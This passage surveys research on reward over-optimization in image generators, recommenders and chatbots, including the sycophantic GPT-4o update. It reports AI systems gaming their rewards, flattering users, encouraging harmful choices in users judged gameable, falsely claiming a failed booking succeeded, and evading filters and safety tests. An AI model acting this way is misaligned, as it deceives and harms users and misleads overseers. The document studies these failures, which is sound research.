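Clark and colleagues' scores roughly indicate how much of an increase is specific to one scorer. Untuned Stable Diffusion averaged 0.2695 on HPSv2, and the best of the eight existing generators in their comparison averaged 0.2786. Tuning on HPSv2 raised the average to 0.3536, far above all of them, so HPSv2 was probably extrapolating. Tuning on PickScore instead raised the HPSv2 average only to 0.2870, about a fifth of the gain from tuning on HPSv2. The rest of that gain may not all be exploitation, since HPSv2 may capture preferences that PickScore misses. But both scorers start from the same version of CLIP, so even the smaller gain could include errors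 they share.

Black and colleagues had no automatic way to decide when to stop training, so they looked through the saved versions of each generator and used the last one before its pictures began to deteriorate.

### Why the score can't detect sameness

Suppose the generator produces picture x with probability p(x) for some prompt. Training maximizes the average score,

J = Σ p(x) r(x).

If one picture of a wolf scores 7.0 and another 6.9, a generator that draws each half the time averages 6.95, while one that always draws the first averages 7.0. Moving probability from any picture to a higher-scoring one raises J, so J is highest when the generator draws only the best picture. If several pictures tie for first place, J is the same whether the generator draws all of them or only one, because each picture is scored separately.

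This remains true even if r perfectly measures how much people like each picture. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that the loss of variety follows from maximizing expected reward, whereas Clark and colleagues had earlier taken it as a sign of deficiencies in existing rewards. A better scorer could remove the shortcut with the turtles, but it would still give one picture of a wolf the highest score, and training would still favour that picture over the others.

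Clark and colleagues randomly disabled up to 95% of the LAION predictor during training, but the generator still collapsed. The same argument explains why. Averaged over these random changes, the predictor still scores each picture separately and has its own maximum. They also rewarded differences between the images in a batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylized.

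A penalty for drifting from the original generator works better in principle. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p₀ is the original generator, the best new distribution is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β).

If the two wolves were equally likely at first, a β of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other. With a β of 0.01, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the lower-scoring wolf almost never appears. The penalty only preserves some of the original generator's variety and doesn't reward variety itself.

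### Current methods and exploits

Many newer generators use flow matching, which also turns noise into a picture step by step but normally follows a fixed path. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add randomness to each step so that reinforcement learning has alternatives to compare. They use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and each picture's advantage is

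Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Many variants have followed. According to *DiverseGRPO* (2025), most improve efficiency without addressing the loss of variety. PickScore and HPSv2 are still common rewards, though developers now often combine them with others. *Flow-DPPO* (2026), for example, tunes FLUX2-klein with a reward that combines the two with CLIP and GenEval2, a test of whether the picture contains what the prompt specifies.

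The exploits have changed less than the methods. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and drifted toward anime when the prompt didn't specify a style. PickScore, which wasn't used as the reward, rose with the reward at first, then stalled or fell. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) lists repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns. *PAST* (August 2026) still described the problem as unresolved.

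### A rising score and oversaturated pictures

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several rewards on the same generator, FLUX.1-dev. They trained on 5,000 prompts, using groups of eight pictures per prompt. When HPSv2 was the reward, its score kept rising, but from about step 160 the pictures became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model fitted to score images, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark.

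The researchers then tested the tuned generators on 600 new prompts. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether each picture contained the details in its prompt, and the results appear in the table as the prompt test. None of the runs used the scores in the last three columns as a reward.

| Training reward | Prompt test | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
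| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, as win rates | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Training on HPSv2 raised all three of the other preference scores, so a developer who used them as independent checks would have concluded that the pictures had improved. The scorers probably all rate vivid colour highly, so they provide much less independent evidence than three separate panels of people would. The prompt test score fell, however, with the largest drop in following a requested style, from 83.9 to 75.2. This is consistent with the generator having begun to use one style for everything.

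No human raters chose between tuned and untuned pictures. Five people did check a sample of 400 of Gemini's judgments, and Gemini agreed with their majority on 83%. The oversaturation and darkness are the researchers' own observations. They are probably right about damage this visible, but we can't tell how much viewers would have minded it, or whether they would have accepted darker pictures that matched the prompt better.

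### Rewarding wins instead of scores

Wang and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores. If four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would give the same advantages, so trivial differences drive training as strongly as large ones.

They remedy this by having a vision-language model compare every pair of pictures in the group and using each picture's share of wins as its reward. This gave the best results in every column of the table. It still performed fairly well when they reversed a random 10% of the comparisons, scoring 67.92 on the prompt test.

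The paper's explanation for the improvement is incomplete, though. Four pictures in a clear order have win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Pref-GRPO also divides these by their standard deviation, which produces the same four advantages as before. Win rates do remove the extra credit for an outlier, so a freak high score has less influence on the generator. With raw scores, a picture that scores far above seven similar ones has an advantage of about 2.6. With win rates and a clear order, the top picture of eight gets about 1.5, however far ahead it is.

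The fifth row of the table helps separate the effect of the method from that of the judge. Here the researchers kept UnifiedReward as the scorer and only converted its scores into win rates. The drift toward darkness shrank substantially, but the prompt test score rose by just 0.7 points. Replacing UnifiedReward with the pairwise judge added another 5.1 points, so most of the measured gain came from the new judge.

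Pairwise rewards don't solve the problem of sameness either, because each picture still wins or loses on its own merits. There is no penalty for generating eight near-copies of a good picture.

### Combining rewards and detecting artifacts

Adding CLIP to HPSv2 reduced the oversaturation in Wang and colleagues' pictures but did not remove it. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, got a similar result by combining HPS with Grounding DINO, an object detector. Tuning on HPS alone produced excessive colour, while tuning on the detector alone produced simple scenes centred on one object. The combination was more stable, but the pictures still looked saturated. Under every reward they tried, the generator also produced malformed objects, such as duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

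To test whether the scorers could detect such faults, they assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each pair generated from the same prompt. People had labelled one picture in each pair as free of artifacts and the other as flawed. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, little better than guessing, and ImageReward did so in about two thirds. LAION's predictor did so in only 42%, so it slightly favoured the flawed pictures. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Maximizing any of these scores therefore does little to prevent faults such as an extra arm.

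Hong and colleagues therefore built a separate detector, ArtifactReward. It prompts an existing vision-language model with a question about whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probability of the answer "no" as the reward. An automatic search used about 200 labelled examples to improve the wording of the question. The detector gave a higher reward to the clean picture in 80% of the pairs.

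They then tuned the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the generator Janus-Pro and had GPT-4o grade the results from 0 to 1.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 1B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3550 | 0.5470 | 0.3790 | 0.5528 |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.4745 | 0.6115 | 0.6530 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.4805 | 0.5697 | 0.5960 | 0.6755 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.5760 | 0.6605 | 0.5470 | 0.5815 |

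HPS raised the small generator's realism but lowered the large one's. This resembles the speech results, where a flawed reward helped more when the starting point was poor. The detector raised realism for both sizes but somewhat reduced aesthetics, a drop Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

The detector is promising, but people labelled only the test pairs. GPT-4o graded the tuned generators, so the improvement in the table reflects only that model's grades. ArtifactReward is also a fitted score that is wrong on about a fifth of the test pairs, and a longer tuning run could produce pictures that it scores too highly.

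Other researchers have changed how strongly training optimizes the reward. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that the highest achievable score varies by prompt. If training uses the same target for every prompt, the generator can approach it on some prompts only by exploiting the scorer. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) takes gradients from a version of the scorer that is less sensitive to small changes in the picture and in the scorer's weights. This resembles the smoothing defences for quality metrics.

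### Staying close to the original generator

The drift penalty has the most consistent support. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty is a weighted squared difference between the tuned and original networks' predictions at each step. Liu and colleagues found that with a suitable penalty, training took longer but reached the same high reward as without one and preserved picture quality. They conclude that the penalty does more than early stopping would, which Black and colleagues had doubted based on work on text models. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports a similar result for a related type of generator. The GenEval reward reached 0.93 with or without the penalty, but most other scores were much better with it. In *Flow-DPPO*, a moderate penalty reduced early exploitation of PickScore and HPSv2 without lowering any final reward.

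The evidence is mixed. Clark and colleagues tuned a generator on HPSv2, checked the results with PickScore, and got a better trade-off from a simpler method. Their training method, DRaFT, stores what the generator learns as an addition to its original weights, so they multiplied this addition by a number below 1 after training. This moves the generator part of the way back to its original state, and a developer can choose how far without another training run.

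A developer could easily miss the loss of variety. When Liu and colleagues used PickScore as the reward without the penalty, variety collapsed, but picture quality did not fall on the four automatic scores they used as checks, all of which grade one picture at a time. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward into a "gold score" for detecting over-optimization, and describes exploitation of PickScore as relatively minor. That may be correct for picture quality, but a gold score of this kind can't detect that the pictures have become alike.

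Entropy, which Jade used to judge how settled its streaming policy was, doesn't reveal the collapse either. At each step, a flow model trained this way draws from a normal distribution with a preset variance. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variance, so it stays constant even if every starting noise comes to produce the same wolf. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) reports that entropy stayed constant while variety collapsed. The paper proposes adding a measure of how varied the finished pictures look to the reward, so that the reward depends on more than one picture at a time.

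## Recommenders and chatbots trained on predicted user satisfaction

People who rate a video codec or an image generator usually see a few outputs and leave. A chatbot or a recommender system, which picks the videos or articles someone sees next, may interact with the same person for years. Either can change what that person likes or believes, and therefore how they rate it later.

A high predicted score can mislead developers in three ways. Suppose a chatbot learns from a model that predicts whether users will react to a reply with a heart. First, the model may overestimate how many hearts users will leave, which counting hearts in a live trial will reveal. Second, the model may predict hearts correctly, but hearts may be a poor sign of satisfaction, as when someone hearts a flattering reply and later regrets acting on it. To detect this, developers have to ask people later or in some other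 way. Third, the chatbot may change the user. After months of flattery, someone may sincerely come to prefer it, and would say so in any survey.

### Filling in the missing survey answers

Recommenders usually learn from engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, because every visit produces this data. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google, 2021) compared engagement with survey answers for more than two million interactions on a large commercial platform. People who had finished the same share of an item often gave it quite different ratings.

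The researchers wanted to reward the recommender for satisfaction too, but only about 2% of people answer the platform's surveys and most interactions never lead to one, so roughly one interaction in thousands comes with a rating. They therefore trained a network to fill in the missing answers. It predicts the probability s that the user would rate an item 4 or 5 out of 5, given the user's history, the context (such as the time of day) and the item. The network shares most of its layers with the recommender's policy. These shared layers are trained only on engagement data, which are plentiful, and the survey answers train a few layers on top.

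Most of the answers are 4s and 5s, so a network could look accurate by predicting satisfaction everywhere. Christakopoulou and colleagues gave low ratings three to five times the normal weight in training, then rescaled the predictions to match the actual mix of answers. The policy's reward is

reward = engagement × s if s > 0.75, and 0 otherwise.

If engagement is measured in minutes watched, ten minutes on an item with an s of 0.9 earn 9 points, and ten minutes on one with an s of 0.7 earn nothing. Twenty-five minutes on an item with an s of 0.76 earn 19 points, so a long item that barely passes the threshold can outscore a short one with a much higher s. The policy can still earn more by increasing engagement, but only with items that the network predicts people will like.

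Two precautions limit the damage from a bad prediction. The policy trains on engagement alone until the satisfaction network is reasonably accurate, much as Jade relied on its linear model before its neural network. In addition, the policy only nominates candidates, and a separate model selects which of them the user sees.

### A month of live traffic

The researchers compared this policy with one trained only on engagement, using randomly assigned users, for more than a month.

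| Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% | Users |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% | Users |
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% | Another fitted model |
| Unsatisfied engagement | −0.93% | Another fitted model |
| Likes | +0.53% | Users |
| Dislikes | −1.11% | Users |
| Dismissals | −3.03% | Users |

Christakopoulou and colleagues relied mainly on the two rows from the fitted model because survey answers were so rare. This model has different inputs and a different design from the reward network, so it is a better check than the reward. But both models predict survey answers, so they may share errors. When the researchers had the reward network predict "satisfied or not" instead of the exact rating, the live metric improved more. They suspect this was because the evaluation model was trained with a similar loss. If so, the change made the two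 models' predictions more similar and may not have made users any more satisfied.

The changes in likes, dislikes and dismissals are more convincing because the satisfaction network was not trained on any of them. Likes rose, and dislikes and dismissals fell. The gains are small, but they make it unlikely that the policy was mostly exploiting mispredictions. They can't show whether people were glad a month later to have spent their time this way.

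The threshold also mattered. Multiplying engagement by s without a cut-off reduced unsatisfied engagement but didn't significantly increase the satisfied kind.

### Who answers the survey

The satisfaction network learns about ratings only from the 2% who reply. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues reported in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020) that people were more likely to answer about items they were satisfied with.

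Suppose 1,000 satisfied and 1,000 dissatisfied users see a survey, and 3% of the satisfied and 1% of the dissatisfied answer. The platform receives 30 good ratings and 10 bad ones, so measured satisfaction is 75% when actual satisfaction is 50%. At those response rates, an item that just passes the recommender's 0.75 threshold satisfies about half of the people who see it. The 2021 system's rescaling doesn't reduce this error, because it matches the predictions to the answers received.

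The 2020 paper's remedy is to have a second network predict the probability p that a user will answer, and to weight each answer by 1/p:

L = Σ (1/pᵢ) × (error on answer i).

In the example, each good rating then counts for 33.3 people and each bad one for 100, which restores the thousand on each side.

This works only if p differs between satisfied and dissatisfied users. The second network predicts p from the user, the item and the context, because there is no rating from someone who didn't reply. If two people have the same history and watch the same video, it gives them the same p. If the bored one ignores the survey and the delighted one answers, no weighting can recover the missing opinion. The method corrects for differences between kinds of users and items, but not for how a user feels about a particular item. Very large weights also make training unstable, so the researchers capped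 them and accepted some remaining bias.

In a live trial, a ranking system that used the reweighted predictions reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. Such engagement fell most among the users who answered surveys least and rose slightly among those who answered most, as one would expect if the old model had favored frequent responders at the expense of other users.

### Predicting a heart

Chatbot developers have similar trouble collecting opinions. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) collects behaviour logs and explicit satisfaction scores for the AI overviews that search engines generate, so that a model can learn to infer satisfaction from behaviour. Meta used the heart reactions that people can leave by pressing on a reply in its Meta AI chatbot, which they do for about one reply in a thousand.

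In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, P[Love], to predict the probability that a reply would receive a heart. The training data was a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts. They chose hearts over other signals partly because new users who left more of them were more likely to return in their second week. The link is weak at realistic rates, since a 10-percentage-point increase in a user's share of hearted replies went with only 8% higher odds of returning, and the average share is 0.1%. People who enjoy a chatbot are probably more likely to do both, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would bring users back.

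P[Love] predicted live results well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them directly optimized for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live trials.

Han and colleagues then used P[Love] as a reward, alongside one model that scored helpfulness and another that scored safety. They trained three versions of the chatbot, keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same and varying the weight on P[Love]. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

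| Weight on P[Love] | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions trained for hearts. The paper's summary nevertheless describes the 28% gain as achieved "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. Part of the conflict arises because users seldom heart even justified refusals, so P[Love] sometimes penalizes them.

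The gain in hearts at the higher weight is clearly above zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 37%. The smaller gain is less certain, because its interval runs from 0.7 to 19% and assumes independent prompts, although one user can send many.

### "Bye! Sending love!"

The version with the higher weight also began ending conversations before users had finished. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, then did the same on the next turn. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

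Han and colleagues traced this to the training data. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. P[Love] learned this correlation, and the policy produced goodbyes without the pleasant conversations that had earned the hearts. P[Love] mispredicted because it used a correlation in old conversations to predict the effect of a new behaviour.

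However, the extra goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. Per million replies, the strongly weighted version said goodbye about 20,800 more times than the baseline and earned about 280 more hearts. Even if every extra goodbye doubled the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the gain probably came from a change in tone, since the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

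P[Love] correctly predicted how users would react to the chatbot's warmer tone. Some users surely enjoyed it, but the number of hearts doesn't show whether people were better served.

The way the rewards were combined may have contributed to the problem. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model never scored replies to the P[Love] prompts. The mixed loss for image codecs, by contrast, applied every measure to every picture. Han and colleagues suggest counting P[Love] only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, which should rule out saying goodbye in answer to gibberish, but they had not yet tried this.

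*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over several time spans instead of one reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour is raising the reward and penalize it. For example, a needless goodbye might raise the predicted hearts but should lower the predicted chance that the user continues.

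Meta's later work on character chatbots gave such signals a smaller role. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger in *CharacterFlywheel*. They tried models that predicted hearts, thumbs and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, but found the signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They kept only the models for continuing and thumbs up, which they used to select training examples. The main reward came from a model fitted to paid annotators' choices.

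That reward also failed once, with version 12. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. But in a seven-day trial, engagement depth (how much active users used the product) fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time, so a warning was available before the trial. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two models' results as a sign of over-optimization and aim to keep the win rate below 65%. The next three versions raised engagement again. The limit seems sensible, but they derived it from a single clear failure, and they changed the training data at the same time, partly to reduce a surge in emojis.

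They also found that reward models went out of date quickly. On annotators' live chats from the next batch of data, a model's choices were right 50 to 55% of the time, close to guessing. Adding the new batch to the training data raised this to between 63 and 67%. In a live comparison, training on prompts from the latest chatbot's conversations increased depth of engagement by 10.6% compared with training on older prompts. Like the new ratings in Q+, this keeps the data close to what the policy currently does, but it doesn't make engagement a better measure of satisfaction.

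### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27 the company had changed the model's standing instructions in response, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

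OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the cause. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can favour agreeable replies. Other changes involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

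Changes that are harmless individually could add up to this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.2 points more than a flattering one, and each of two new signals gives the flattering reply 0.12 points more. The honest reply still scores 0.08 higher when either signal is added alone, but the flattering one scores 0.04 higher when both are added, so testing one change at a time would not reveal the problem.

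OpenAI presents this as an early assessment. It reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal. The account is good evidence that the company's tests missed the problem, though, because OpenAI would have preferred to report that they caught it.

The offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the evaluations required before release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage. If people approve of flattery at first, it will score well on these measures, as it did on the new reward.

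Expert testers, who talk with each model before release, came closest to detecting the sycophancy. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the positive metrics and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI said it would treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as possible reasons to block a release, even when trials look good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These changes let a few people's judgment overrule a metric, which would have helped in April. A sycophancy test should catch a repeat of this failure, but it probably won't catch a new kind of failure.

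In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change addresses approval that people later regret, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, and using it raises a further problem if the chatbot can affect what satisfies people in the long term.

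### A policy that singles out a few users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to test whether feedback from a small minority can have much influence on a chatbot that serves everyone. One language model played the chatbot, and others played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, training made the highly rated replies more likely and the poorly rated ones less likely.

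In one setting, the chatbot played a therapist, and simulated users consulted it about a temptation, such as drug use. Some users, whom the researchers called gameable, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the others rewarded it for sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while behaving properly with the other 98%.

This follows from the way the reward adds up. If a share g of users is gameable, the average reward is

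J = (1 − g) × (reward from other users) + g × (reward from gameable users).

A chatbot that can't tell gameable users from others has to use one style for both. If encouragement gains one point with a gameable user and loses one with anyone else, it raises the average score only when g, the share of gameable users, is above 50%. A chatbot that can tell them apart can choose the highest-scoring style for each group, so encouraging gameable users raises the average score whenever g is above zero. A small g slows the learning but doesn't change which behaviour scores highest.

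The chatbot could tell gameable users from others because each conversation began with a description of the user. The descriptions of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, but Williams and colleagues report that the result also held without such hints. In a real product, the user's earlier messages and the chatbot's memory could provide similar clues. Paid annotators are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about who will rate it.

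Common tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. Those tests contain few or no conversations with the clues that trigger the behaviour. Inspecting conversations from training worked better when the harm was blatant.

The researchers tried mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the test scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired when the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded. The filter stopped these false reports, but the chatbot then learned a behavior the filter was worse at recognizing as harmful, which was to talk people out of travelling, for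 instance by questioning the weather at their destination.

Experiments like these show that, if users give a certain kind of feedback, ordinary training can lead a model to find a harmful strategy, use it selectively and get past plausible safeguards. They can't show how many real people would give that feedback, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users gameable. Real users are also less consistent than a prompted model, and most leave no rating, so the signal from 2% of them might be too faint to learn from. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as some such minority exists. That seems a good reason to look for the behaviour, but it doesn't establish how common the behaviour is.

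### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related patterns among real users. They used privacy-preserving automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and flagged those that might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that weren't their own or act against their values. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate persecution stories. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

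Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, the flagged ones received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

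This is the best evidence here that users' real approval can reward the wrong thing. If a developer trained on these thumbs ratings, the reward would on average favour the flagged conversations, even if the ratings were predicted without error. Some users later said they regretted sending messages the chatbot had written, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

The evidence is limited because people who rate conversations are not typical users. The tools also measured mostly potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards. Sharma and colleagues accept that some people may want to hand over decisions, in which case they rated the reply sincerely and perhaps even correctly. The study doesn't show that training on feedback caused the flagged replies. Conversations with such replies became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers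 don't know why, and a change in who left ratings could explain it.

### When satisfaction rises because the user has changed

A recommender that plans ahead can score higher by changing what its users like, even if it predicts their satisfaction perfectly. Suppose a user's satisfaction with documentaries is always 0.6, while satisfaction with prank videos starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 with each one watched, up to 0.9. Ten documentaries give a total of 6.0, and ten prank videos give 7.2. A policy that considers only the next video always picks a documentary, but one that maximizes the total over all ten picks prank videos, and the user comes to prefer them.

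Christakopoulou and colleagues' recommender has this structure, because it credits each recommendation with later rewards as well as the immediate one, though later rewards count for less. Crediting later rewards also lets a recommender introduce someone to a kind of music that takes a few hours to appreciate. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) simulates users whose interests shift with what they consume, partly to study how a policy learns to influence them. In its experiments, users' interests determine what they choose, but their satisfaction depends only on the quality of the document. If some topics have better documents, a policy can do well by drawing users toward those topics. This influence seems benign because the designers decided in advance that quality was what counted. A model of real people's satisfaction is fitted only to their answers, which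 the policy has helped to shape.

Williams and colleagues distinguish between exploiting flaws in how people give feedback, which they call feedback gaming, and making deeper, more lasting changes to people's preferences, which others call tampering. They classify their results as feedback gaming. The closest they came to tampering was in a setting where users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. This changed users' decisions, but not necessarily their preferences. Conversations in this setting had only two turns, and in exploratory runs with up to ten, training was too unstable for harmful behaviour to increase further.

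So there is a clear incentive to change users, but little direct evidence that a deployed system has done so because of its satisfaction reward. The live trials described here weren't designed to look for this effect. CharacterFlywheel's lasted a week. Google's lasted more than a month, which might be long enough, but it measured reactions to whatever each policy recommended. A better test would assign people to different policies for several months, then give everyone the same recommendations and compare their ratings. Any difference would come from the policies' effects on users. Researchers would still have to ask users whether they welcomed the change, and a policy that had changed their tastes might also have changed their answer.

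## Reward models for language models

Meta's main reward for its character chatbots came from a model fitted to annotators' choices, the standard method for language models. Researchers have measured over-optimization more systematically for these reward models than for any media score, but mostly using other models in place of people.

### Choices between answers and a charge for drift

An annotator reads a prompt x and two answers, then picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer returns a single score, r(x, y), for an answer y. Developers fit it with a pairwise loss that pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's. Jade used the same loss for streaming sessions.

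The policy is the language model that writes the answers. Reinforcement learning changes it to maximize

J = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the tuned one and β sets the price of moving away from the start. As with image generators, the KL divergence measures this drift:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

If the starting model gives each of two answers half the time and the tuned model gives the first one 90% of the time, the drift is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A model that hasn't changed has a drift of 0. The answers that annotators rated were usually much like the starting model's, so penalizing drift keeps the tuned model's answers close to ones that were rated.

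Best-of-n selection needs no training. The model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. To find its drift, rank all possible answers by reward and let u, from 0 to 1, be an answer's position in the ranking. A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, while the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The drift is therefore

KL = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

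Picking the highest-reward answer from n candidates gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original model's is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for 100 candidates and only 8.2 for 10,000. The derivation assumes that no two answers get the same reward, but a model often gives the same short answer twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in general.

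### A large model in place of people

Tracking real satisfaction throughout training would take an enormous number of ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels. They then optimized against each small model and scored the results with the large one, whose score they call the gold score.

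As optimization went on, the small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d).

R is the gain over the starting model. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. Reaching it takes about 1,400 candidates. The gain is 1.18 with 100 candidates and 1.16 with 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is bd.

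Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for at most 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the fall came later. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, and its score peaked at almost the same drift.

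In these experiments, the drift penalty stopped the policy from moving further, but at any given drift the gold score was the same with or without it, so stopping early would have worked as well. Black and colleagues had this result on text models in mind when they doubted the penalty for image generators. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to extrapolation. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Noise can't explain the fall, because in the best-of-100 arithmetic, independent normal error reduces every gain by the same proportion, but the true value still rises with the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount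 does no harm. Other kinds of error can make the true score fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

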